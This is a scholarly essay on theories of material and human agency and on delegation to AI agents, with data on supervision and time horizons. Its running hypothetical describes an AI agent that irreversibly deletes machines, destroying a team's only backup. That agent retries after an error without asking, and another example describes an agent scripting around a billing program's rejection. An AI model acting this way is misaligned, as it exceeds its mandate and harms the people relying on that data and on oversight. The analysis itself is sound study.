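Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, two German sociologists, suggested in 2002 that agency comes in levels. At the causal level, something brings about a change, as a speed bump does when it jolts a car. At the contingent level, it could also have done something else, as a control system could when it chooses which of four lifts to send to the ninth floor. At the intentional level, observers explain its conduct by goals and reasons. People do not always act at the intentional level. Someone who fastens her seat belt out of habit may be acting at little more than the contingent level, like the lift controller.

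The levels make it easier to distinguish an AI agent from a door-closer without first deciding whether the agent has a mind. The agent that shut down the idle machines could have moved the firm to cheaper ones, so it reaches at least the contingent level. But that level is fairly easy to reach. Dice can also land differently, and nobody thinks they choose how to land. What matters is whether the outcome depends on the situation, as the choice of lift depends on where the lifts are. The intentional level has a related problem, because people find it convenient to explain all sorts of things by goals. A homeowner may say that the thermostat wants the room warmer, but a listener learns little about the thermostat from this.

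Michael Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, argues against the strong view that a person and a technology contribute to a joint activity in the same way. He proposes two conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for attributing agency to a material thing. The ontological condition is that the thing belongs to a network of relations with people, in which the human body makes its own irreplaceable contribution. The epistemological condition is that the thing changes how people perceive and understand the world. A blind man's cane meets both conditions. It lets him feel the pavement, but only because he has a body that can hold and move it.

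According to Kirchhoff, agency is therefore not a property of the thing itself. An axe has the ability to chop wood only in relation to someone who can swing it. Similarly, a speed bump in an empty field would slow nobody down. This usefully corrects the idea that objects contain agency. But the two conditions describe what kind of agency things have better than they identify which things have it. They exclude very little, because nearly anything people come across affects how they see the world, and Kirchhoff himself applies them to the hole in the ozone layer.

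### Agency as a product of relations

Other writers think that agency does not belong to people or things separately. Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, developed this position in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), starting from the work of Niels Bohr. A physicist needs an apparatus with fixed parts to measure a particle's position and one with movable parts to measure its momentum, and the same parts cannot be both at once. Barad takes this to mean that the particle has no definite position or momentum apart from the apparatus that measures it.

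Barad extends the conclusion from particles to agency in general. In Barad's account, people and things become distinct within a relation, called "intra-action", rather than existing first as separate agents and then interacting. Agency happens within that relation, and no person or thing possesses it. One of Barad's examples is a 1922 experiment in which Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through a magnetic field onto a plate. They could see no silver until sulphur from Stern's cheap cigars turned the deposit black. Barad counts the cigar as part of the apparatus, along with the salary and social habits that explain why Stern was smoking it.

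The political theorist Jane Bennett applies a similar idea to larger events in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). In August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in North America. Bennett attributes it to an "assemblage", a loose grouping that included power stations, transmission lines, trees, a brush fire, energy companies and the laws that had opened the electricity market to competition. No member caused the blackout alone, and Bennett is wary of blaming one of them for all of it.

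Barad's and Bennett's accounts help prevent explanations from stopping at the nearest person or machine. Wanda Orlikowski later drew on Barad's account in her research on technology in organisations. The weakness of both accounts is that people often need to separate the contributions again. When trees grow near power lines, for example, only the electricity company can decide to keep them apart by trimming the trees. Both Barad and Bennett address responsibility, and Barad argues that people are answerable for where they draw the boundaries between the parts of a situation. But answering for a boundary requires the ability to consider other boundaries, which people have and cigars lack, so Barad's argument restores some of the difference that Pickering insisted on.

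### Is this only causal influence?

A critic can accept all these examples and still object that the word "agency" misleadingly suggests purpose. On this view, "cause" is enough to describe how a spring slams a door or a speed bump jolts a car. The critic can add that if making a difference were enough for agency, a puddle would be an agent because people walk around it.

Defenders of material agency reply that artefacts direct their users' conduct in ways the users did not choose. Latour describes getting into his car in a bad mood and deciding not to wear his seat belt. He put up with the alarm for twenty seconds, then fastened the belt. He then imagines stricter designs, the last of which straps the driver in when the door closes. A puddle also affects what people do, but the seat-belt system enforces the rule that the driver wears a belt whenever the car is moving.

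But legislators and engineers chose that rule, even if the driver did not. The belt may therefore be just their means of controlling him at a distance, which is close to what Gell meant by a secondary agent. Brey (2005) describes a stronger, realist position, which holds that an artefact's agency belongs to the artefact and is not reducible to the agency of the people who produce, regulate or use it. In the same way, a person's act of buying a sandwich is not reducible to other people's actions, although society has shaped it.

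An effect that nobody chose may be no more than causal influence, as when an icy pavement injures someone. The same may be true of the slamming door. It looks like better evidence for the realist than the seat belt only because whoever fitted the spring wanted to keep the heat in and had no wish to injure strangers.

The reply is more convincing for devices that apply a rule to cases nobody considered in advance. A compiler translates programs that its makers never saw, and it can do so correctly or incorrectly, whereas ice cannot make a mistake. People set the standard for a correct translation but did not work out each translation beforehand, so the output is neither an accident nor something the makers had already decided. The compiler has material agency in Leonardi's sense. A speed bump is an actant because it affects how people drive, but it has hardly any material agency, since it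 only stays in place.

If Davidson is right that reasons are causes, human actions have causes too, so a critic can't rule out a compiler's agency just by calling it a complicated cause. On Davidson's theory, the compiler is disqualified because no belief or desire of its own is among the causes of its output. Pickering would not dispute that a machine's performance has no intention behind it. He and the critic could agree about everything the compiler does and still disagree about whether to call it agency.

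## How do human and material agency combine in use?

Researchers who study technology at work can often investigate why two firms respond differently to the same software without deciding whether what a machine does counts as agency. One firm may pay programmers to rewrite the software, while the other reorganises its staff around it. Paul Leonardi's 2011 paper on car engineers explains such differences by how human and material agency fit together over time, which he calls "imbrication".

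The word "imbrication" comes from roofing. Greek and Roman builders overlapped two kinds of tile, the tegula and the imbrex, to carry rain off the roof. The tiles have different shapes, and the roof works because of how they interlock. In Leonardi's comparison, human and material agency also keep their different forms and together make up an organisation's routines and technologies.

### Constraint and affordance

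Leonardi is interested in workplaces where people can change both their technology and their routines. A routine is a pattern of work that people repeat, such as the order in which engineers build a model, run it and discuss the result. When employees cannot achieve a goal, they have to decide whether to change the technology or the routine. Leonardi thinks their choice depends on how they see the technology. If they see it as a constraint that prevents them from reaching their goal, they change it. If they see an affordance, a possibility of reaching a new goal, they change their routine.

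The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for what a thing makes possible for a particular creature. A low wall affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. Similarly, whether a program constrains or affords depends partly on who is using it and what they want. A feature that locks a model after it is submitted constrains an engineer who wants to correct a mistake, but her manager may see it as a chance to start keeping reliable records.

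Leonardi illustrates the framework with a car maker that he calls Autoworks. He interviewed engineers who worked on crash safety, observed them at work, and followed the development of their simulation software, including a program called CrashLab that helped them set up and analyse virtual crashes. In this case, people who perceived constraints changed the technology, and people who perceived affordances changed their routines. A simplified sequence, with invented details, shows how the changes build on each other:

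1. Each engineer decides for herself where to put the virtual sensors in a model, so nobody can compare two engineers' results. The engineers see the software as a constraint, and programmers add a function that places the sensors in the same way every time.
2. The results are now comparable. An engineer notices that she can set her simulation beside a colleague's, which she had not previously thought of doing. The team sees an affordance and starts meeting to compare designs before anyone builds a prototype.
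3. At the meetings, the engineers find that the software displays only one crash at a time. This did not matter when they worked alone, but now it is a constraint, so they ask the programmers to change the display.

The engineers wanted the new display in the third step only because they had begun to hold meetings, and the meetings were possible only because of the change to the sensors. Leonardi describes the routines and technologies that people use at any moment as the result of earlier imbrications. Someone who joins the team after the third step may take both the meetings and the display for granted.

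The case illustrates the framework but does not show how common the pattern is, because it concerns one company whose engineers could get their software changed. A clerk who cannot alter her firm's accounting system may respond to a constraint by changing her routine instead, such as by keeping a private spreadsheet. The pattern also becomes true by definition if a researcher concludes that people perceived a constraint because they changed the technology. Interviews and observation reduce this risk only if they record what people thought of the software before they decided what to do about it.

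### Head and complement

In the sequence above, the software contributes something at every step, but people always decide how to interpret it. The communication scholar James Taylor describes this asymmetry with two terms from grammar. The head of a phrase is the word that the rest depends on, and the complement completes the phrase. In "test the pillar", the head is "test" and the complement is "the pillar". Taylor gives the human "head" status and the tool "complement" status.

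On this view, a tool can be indispensable to an action that is still not the tool's own. The engineer needs the solver to find out how the pillar will crumple, but she is using the solver to test the pillar, and it would be odd to say that the solver is using her. This view departs from the symmetry that Callon and Latour recommended because it ranks the human and material contributions before an observer has described the case.

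Ordinary speech does not always support the ranking. People also say that a satnav sent a driver down a one-way street, which gives the device the leading role. A better reason for giving the engineer head status is that she can drop the test, choose another solver or decide that the pillar doesn't matter, while the solver has no comparable power over her. The ranking then depends on what each party can do, so it could change if the technology changed.

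### Entanglement

Leonardi's framework assumes that human and material agency are separate things that interlock. Wanda Orlikowski and Susan Scott had already questioned this assumption in *Sociomateriality* (2008). They began by arguing that management research had neglected technology. Of the 2,027 research articles that four leading journals published from 1997 to 2006, they found that only 100, or 4.9 per cent, directly addressed the role of technology in organisations.

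Existing research on technology has been divided into two streams. Researchers in the first treat technology and organisations as separate things, one of which affects the other. They might test, for example, whether firms that buy more computers have fewer layers of management. Researchers in the second study how people and technology shape each other through continuing interaction. In the 1980s, for example, Stephen Barley found that two hospitals that installed the same kind of scanner ended up with different relations between their radiologists and technicians.

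Orlikowski and Scott think both streams wrongly assume that people and technology are separate to begin with. They propose a third approach, in which people and things have no inherent properties and acquire their form and capabilities only through their relations. They draw on Barad's idea of entanglement and write "sociomaterial" without a hyphen to show that the social and the material are not two parts joined together. Researchers may still distinguish people from technologies, but the distinction is "analytical only". Under their classification, imbrication would belong mainly to the second stream.

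They quote Latour's example of a battle. He writes that it would be absurd to imagine naked soldiers on one side and a heap of tanks, uniforms and paperwork on the other, and then look for the relation between them. Without the equipment and paperwork, the men would not be an army. The same is partly true of the crash engineers. Much of their expertise is knowing how to read a simulation, so an account of what they can do on their own would leave out most of their job.

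Orlikowski and Scott also ask readers to try to think of doing anything without material means, even clothes, food or a body. Nobody will succeed, but this shows only that people always act with things. Two things can be distinct even if they always occur together. For example, all cooking requires both food and a source of heat, but a cook who burns dinner can sensibly turn down the heat without changing the recipe.

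### One rope or two

Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma object to entanglement mainly because it gives designers nothing to work on. They compare imbrication to two pieces of rope in a tight knot, which somebody could untie with enough effort. Entanglement has only one piece of rope, so there is nothing to untie. If a system works badly, a designer needs to take it apart, change some parts and put it back together.

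Tone Bratteteig and Guri Verne studied how Norwegians estimate their tax payments with an online government service. Some citizens found this frustrating. The cause might be the web page, the tax rules, the tax office's procedures or the citizen's understanding, and each would need a different remedy. Bratteteig and Verne warn that a citizen who sees these as inseparable may give up.

This is a practical argument, and it doesn't show that the world has separable parts. Someone could reply that designers can use the analytical distinction that Orlikowski and Scott allow. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma answer that the difference is sometimes more than analytical. The inner and outer curves of a bent line differ only analytically, because nobody can change one without changing the other. A firm's planning system is different because its internal structure already exists when the clerk starts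 using it.

Critical realists object more generally that things and social structures have powers of their own, whether or not anyone is using or thinking about them. For example, the age structure of a country's population, which Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma also discuss, limits what a government can do about taxes and schools. It results from births decades before the present ministers took office. If people and structures existed only within their present relation, it would be hard to explain how something from the past could limit people now. Similarly, programmers have already settled what software will accept by the time a clerk first logs in.

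The programmers were themselves working with computers, manuals and office rules, so a defender of entanglement can rightly point out that nothing purely material existed at any stage. This does not answer the objection about time, because the product of their work is fixed when the clerk arrives, however entangled that work was. Imbrication is consistent with this because it treats the result of one round as the starting point of the next.

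Although the two sides use different metaphors, they agree on several points. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma accept that technology gets its meaning from social practice and that no description of an event is the only true one. They also accept that entanglement describes smooth use fairly well. Here they follow the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a tool becomes "transparent" to a person while it works. A carpenter hammering a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer as a separate thing only when its head comes loose.

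In the case of the lost backup, the cloud provider could have changed its settings, or the manager could have forbidden deletions, without the other changing anything. The parts were separable in that sense, even if none of them would have erased the disk alone.

Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma describe imbrication as a series of "conversations". They borrow from Peter Galison's history of particle physics, in which one group of physicists made pictures of particles and another relied on counting and statistics. The groups cooperated in what Galison calls a trading zone, developing a limited common language even though they attached different meanings to what they exchanged. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma extend the idea to conversations between people and things, and between one thing and another. The metaphor has limits, because both groups of physicists attached some meaning to the exchange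 and a solver attaches none. But it does cover two machines exchanging results with no person between them.

### Delegation in both directions

In all these accounts, the technology does nothing until somebody uses it. Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping argued in 2021 that research on information systems had made the same assumption. It explained how people use systems to reach their goals, and treated the systems as passive tools that could neither start anything nor take on responsibility for a result. They thought this no longer suited what they called "agentic" systems, which can take over tasks with ambiguous requirements and look for good outcomes under uncertainty. They proposed replacing "use" with "delegation" as the basic relation between a person and such a system.

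Baird and Maruping define delegation as transferring rights and responsibilities for a task. A right is a permission, such as permission to shut machines down. A responsibility is a duty to see that something happens, so a system can have one in this sense even if nobody could sensibly blame it. Baird and Maruping describe the person and the system by the same three attributes: endowments (their abilities and resources), preferences among outcomes, and roles. Three mechanisms connect the person and the system. Appraisal is judging whether the other party suits the task, distribution is dividing the rights and responsibilities, and coordination is keeping the work of the two in line.

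The framework helps explain what went wrong with the cloud bill. The AI agent's endowments included all the access it needed, but apparently no knowledge of what was on the disks. The manager's appraisal may have been right about saving money. The distribution was lopsided, because she gave the agent the right to delete machines but made nobody responsible for checking whether other teams needed them. There was no coordination until morning. "Use" describes the episode less well, since nobody was using the agent when it deleted the machines.

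*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to how people judge such episodes afterwards. It proposes that users care about speed and quality, but also about "delegation fidelity", meaning how closely the system's behaviour matches the terms they believe they set. The theory predicts that fidelity depends on how well the user specifies the task, how well the system's abilities suit the setting, how visible the controls are, and how easily someone can undo a mistake. The manager's agent met its target but would probably score badly on fidelity, because she thought she was asking it to save money, not to delete data. The paper outlines a questionnaire for measuring the quality of a delegation and leaves its validation to later research.

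That theory borrows from the economics of principals and agents, where a principal hires an agent to act for her. Two standard problems in that field are adverse selection, in which the principal cannot tell good agents from bad ones before hiring, and moral hazard, in which she cannot see what the agent does afterwards. Adverse selection applies easily to AI agents, since a buyer may not know what a system can do, but moral hazard applies less well. An estate agent who neglects a sale usually does so because he would rather spend his time on something else. The AI agent that erased the backup had no such motive, and a bonus for careful work would not have helped. Some critics call the borrowing a category error, arguing that the theory presupposes free will and the capacity for responsibility. But the manager could not see what was happening overnight, and that would have been a problem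 even if the agent had no interests at all.

Rights and responsibilities can also pass from the system to a person. *Task delegation from AI to humans* describes increasingly autonomous systems that reverse the usual direction of delegation by guiding what people do. For example, a medical program might classify most scans itself and pass the unclear ones to a radiologist.

*When Algorithms Delegate to Humans* draws on patents and on interviews with drivers and passengers to study how multiple algorithms at the taxi firm Uber delegate tasks to many people at once. Earlier research on delegation had mostly considered one person and one system. At Uber, an algorithm rather than a dispatcher offers a trip to a driver, and a driver who accepts takes on the task of getting the passenger to her destination.

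Taylor's ranking is harder to apply to Uber. The driver uses the app to find passengers, which makes the driver the head, but it is equally true that the firm uses the app to find drivers, which makes the driver closer to a complement. The algorithm is not clearly the head in either description, because people at Uber decided what it should aim for. It does, however, select the driver for each trip, which used to be a person's job.

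### Protocols and actions

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, call the combination of human and material agency "conjoined agency". They distinguish four forms of it by who develops the protocol (the rules for how to carry out a piece of work) and who selects the action in a particular case.

| Form of conjoined agency | Who develops the protocol | Who selects the action | Example |
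|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | An engineer tests a design with a solver |
| Arresting | People | Technology | A contract written in code releases a payment when goods arrive |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A program learns from old loans which applicants are risky, and a loan officer decides |
| Automating | Technology | Technology | A program learns what fraud looks like and blocks suspicious payments |

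The two middle forms are easy to confuse, but they limit people in nearly opposite ways. The parties to a coded contract know the rule because people wrote it, but they cannot make an exception when the payment is due. The loan officer can make as many exceptions as she likes, though she may not know the rule she is departing from.

Murray and colleagues write that newer technologies can "exercise intentionality" over protocols or actions, which is a stronger claim than their classification needs. We can determine whether a person or a program picked the payment to block without deciding whether the program had an intention. A coded contract, for example, clearly belongs in the second row even though it has no intentions.

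The agent with the cloud bill belongs in the last row because it worked out a rule, to remove machines that had been idle for weeks, and applied it to particular machines. But the classification does not show that the manager set the goal, or who gave the agent the power to delete machines. People can therefore have very different amounts of control over two automating systems. The form can also change during a task. If the agent had stopped to ask which idle machines it could remove, the arrangement would have been augmenting while the manager answered.

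*Competing With Smart Machines* (2025), on a "dark side" of conjoined agency, belongs to a line of research by scholars who consider semi-automation more likely than mass unemployment. If they are right, the arrangements in the table's mixed rows will remain common, and many people will work alongside systems that do part of what used to be their job.

### Homo agenticus

Leonardi returned to the subject in 2025 with an essay about "Homo agenticus", the human being in an age of agentic AI. He describes loops in which agency passes between people and AI systems, and considers how power shifts and responsibility circulates within them. For instance, a manager asks an agent to plan a budget, the agent asks an employee to confirm some figures, and the employee confirms them after reading a summary that the agent wrote. The agent and the employee have relied on each other, so it is difficult to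 say where in the loop the decision was made.

Such loops challenge his earlier framework. At the car maker, the next change depended on a person perceiving either a constraint or an affordance. An AI agent that writes and runs code can skip that step. If a billing program rejects its request, the agent may write a script to get around this, changing the firm's technology without anyone perceiving a constraint. Employees may discover the script months later, perhaps when it fails.

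Imbrication still describes part of this. People inherit the script as part of their infrastructure, and when they find it they can delete it or start to rely on it. But some rounds now consist of one piece of software adjusting to another. The 2011 framework explains change by what people perceive, so it does little to explain why those rounds went as they did.

### What organisation scholars still dispute

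Research on these questions is at an early stage. *Agentic Organizations* (2026) is a call for papers from the Journal of Management Information Systems on how to design, govern and manage AI agents. Baird is one of the guest editors, and full papers are due in February 2027.

Researchers disagree about what to study. Baird and Maruping took one person and one system as their basic unit, which suits the manager and her agent but not Uber's drivers. *Behind the Paper*, an author's account of an article on "co-agency" between people and AI, recommends including the institution as well. It proposes examining who takes the initiative, how far the system's decisions extend, who oversees it, and who answers for the result. A capable system may operate under weak supervision, and on this view the supervision matters more than how autonomous the system appears. Other scholars object to starting from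 separate actors at all. They prefer to study how action unfolds over time, because once researchers have divided it into people and systems, they have to add agency back to each.

Scholars also disagree about whether agency is something a system has. *Agents Without Agency* draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people settle who counts as an agent in their dealings with one another, and that agency is not a property anyone can locate in an individual or measure. Who counts can vary with the observer and the legal setting. The paper adds that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame away from the companies.

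The incentive is a good reason for caution when a company describes its own product. But the argument applies better to the status of agent than to everything researchers have meant by agency. What the manager's colleagues want from the conversation may well affect whether they call the system an agent, but it doesn't change whether a person or a program chose the disk, which they can look up in the logs.

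## What do people settle for an AI agent, and what does it settle itself?

The logs in the cloud-bill case record that a program picked the disk with the backup on it. Before that, people had decided how to train the agent's model, which rules to teach it, which accounts it could use and what it should achieve. Each decision narrowed what the agent might do that night, but none specified which disk to pick.

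Some of these decisions constrain the agent more than others. Withholding a permission removes an option altogether, whereas training and written instructions only make some actions more likely than others. An agent instructed not to delete files will usually comply, but it can still delete them if it has permission to.

### From training to the first command

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, an automatic procedure changes these numbers until the model predicts text well. Developers choose the text and the procedure, but they do not choose the patterns the model picks up, and there are far too many patterns for anyone to review. Chai and Railton point out that this stage relies on generic learning algorithms and a great deal of data instead of explicit rules.

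Developers then usually train the model with rewards. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a score, *R*, and the training procedure changes the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, which raises the average *R* over many attempts. People decide what earns a high score but not how the model earns it, so a habit that raises the score can survive even if nobody wanted it.

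Chai and Railton describe one welcome and one unwanted result of such training. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed human input, and it made entirely new moves. OpenAI withdrew a release of ChatGPT because its answers had become increasingly flattering and less useful after a change apparently meant only to make them more agreeable.

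An agent could also develop a tendency to press on with a task without anyone choosing it. If most training tasks end in a pass or a fail, finishing earns a reward and stopping to ask a question may earn nothing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), training with rewards has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. For example, it is much easier to check that a bill has fallen by a fifth than to check that nobody needed the data on the disks.

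Developers also write rules of conduct in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions that the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Such a rule doesn't specify which tasks count as ambiguous. The manager's request did not look ambiguous, so a model that followed the rule might still not have asked her anything.

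The firm that deploys the agent adds its own instructions, connects the tools and sets the permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) stress in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that these choices can greatly change what an agent can do even when the underlying model stays the same. Somebody at the manager's firm gave the agent permission to shut machines down permanently, although permission to pause them might have been enough.

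The manager's own request included only a target, with no deadline or list of machines that were off limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard a goal as more complex when it includes a constraint, such as not letting something else happen along the way. The manager would have agreed at once that the agent should not destroy backups, but she never said so.

The agent settled the rest. It turned the target into the subgoal of finding machines that nobody used, and then turned that subgoal into commands. It also had to react to errors. Suppose its first command failed because the provider refuses to delete a running machine. The agent switched the machines off and repeated the command, though it could have stopped for the night and left a question for the manager. People find it hard to settle such reactions in advance, because they would have to anticipate both the error and the right response.

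### The cloud bill, step by step

| Step | Who or what settled it | Did anyone foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the bill by a fifth | The manager | Yes |
| Let the agent shut machines down permanently | Whoever at the firm set its permissions | Yes, as a general power |
| Erase a machine's disk when it shuts down permanently | The cloud provider's setting, which the firm left alone | The provider did |
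| Carry on without asking | Training; possibly nobody chose it | Perhaps as a general tendency |
| Look for idle machines | The agent | No, though the manager could have guessed |
| Treat "idle for weeks" as "not needed" | The agent | No |
| Delete the machines instead of pausing them | The agent | No |
| Switch them off after the error and try again | The agent | No |
| Keep the only backup on an idle machine | The other team | The team knew where the backup was, but did not expect the deletion |
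| Lose the backup | Nobody; it followed from the other steps | No |

The manager set the goal, and the agent chose most of the means of reaching it. The agent's tendency to carry on without asking is harder to attribute. The developer's training produced it, but the developer may never have chosen it, and the manager may not have known about it.

Between them, the people involved knew almost every fact that mattered, but nobody put the facts together. The provider knew that permanent shutdown erases disks, the other team knew that it had only one copy, and the manager knew that the agent would be looking for savings. Someone could have foreseen the loss, although nobody did, and that matters for who should answer for it.

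The agent's output follows from the numbers produced in training and the text the agent received, but, as with a compiler's translations, nobody worked it out beforehand. The software also usually picks at random among likely outputs, so a second run with the same request might have moved the firm to cheaper machines. "The agent settled it" here means only that the step was selected while the agent was running, and not by a person.

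### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe how people and agents can divide work using five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. Their example request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, and summarises a report if she asks.
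2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. If the agent cannot read an article behind a paywall, it tells her and she decides what to do. She can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead and asks the user for advice and preferences. She can pause it or request changes, but she may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments. It turns to her only when it is stuck, for instance without a password, or needs her to sign off a consequential action.
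5. Observer: the agent works around every obstacle itself. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

The manager's agent could have been at the fourth level if the firm had put deletion on a list of actions that need approval. Instead, the agent needed no approval for anything it did, and the manager was not even observing it. The levels describe how involved a design allows or requires a user to be, but a user may be less involved in practice.

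Even an approval step might not have saved the backup. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever an agent proposes, and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential. Shutting down an idle machine, for example, looks harmless. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that can earn money alone.

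They suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a threshold, they let a user approve actions, then give advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needs to pass. This fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is a design decision, because an agent may need less help than it is designed to ask for. A very capable agent could pass without help and rank at level five, even if its developer had designed it to consult the user before every step.

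### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four separate scales, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity covers how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They rated four systems, including a Waymo driverless car and AlphaGo, an earlier Go program than AlphaZero:

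| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo could only place stones on a board while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. A single scale of independence would not show this difference.

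The efficacy scale fits the cloud-bill agent less well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which people have to turn the agent's output into real effects. An agent that deletes a disk by sending a command fits none of these. It has no robot arm, but it needs no person to act for it, and an erased disk can be harder to restore than some physical damage is to repair. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that software commands let Claude affect the world more directly, but still place it mainly in a mediated environment.

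How much an agent can do and how independently it acts also vary separately in practice. Anthropic had a Claude model rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories scored 4.8 for risk but 2.9 for autonomy. An agent that can move such chemicals has considerable agency in Feng and colleagues' sense, but these agents seemed to be following explicit instructions. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, because the agents ran on their own but could do little damage. Anthropic could not always tell whether the actions were real or simulated.

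### How long do agents work unattended?

Most stretches of unattended work are short. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that threshold then fell somewhat.

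People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. According to Anthropic, they stop checking each action beforehand and instead step in when something goes wrong. This kind of supervision works only if somebody is watching, and nobody was watching on the night of the deletion.

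Claude also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of the stops that Anthropic analysed, and asked for approval before acting in 11 per cent. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or to correct something. The other team's backup was missing context of this kind.

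Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions concerned details such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

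Claude took about ten actions per request, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about twelve for people who knew their subject well and about five for novices. Knowledgeable users may therefore decide fewer of the steps themselves than novices do, while having a clearer idea of what the result should be.

These sessions probably give too reassuring a picture of unattended work, because the study left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity. Anthropic's February report included a broader sample of agents that other firms had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of their actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex, where an agent has the most to settle.

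Running several agents at once makes close supervision even harder. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the top 1 per cent of users inside the company each regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to at least two and a half agents working around the clock.

People still intervene in agents' work, even inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of agents in its own research, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) describes those hours as the time the agents took, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them as the estimated time a person would have needed. Anthropic staff told outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026 that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully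 autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### What a time horizon measures

People often make the same mistake about the best-known measure of AI agents, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

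*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *p(t)* is the agent's estimated chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half. The formula does not include the agent's running time.

A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours. It also won't necessarily succeed half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results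 on the rest.

Anthropic compared METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. It warned that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's agents work without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code's users interrupt. In OpenAI's usage data for May 2026, 25.6 per cent of sampled individual users made a request that a model judged equivalent to more than eight hours of human work, but this estimate does not measure how long an agent worked alone.

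By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on work that required judgement.

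Equal proportional increases in a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

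The length of task that an agent completes half the time is also a poor guide to what someone can safely leave running overnight. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests. Real work is messier, partly because it depends on facts that nobody has written down, such as the location of a backup.

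### Does an agent set any goals of its own?

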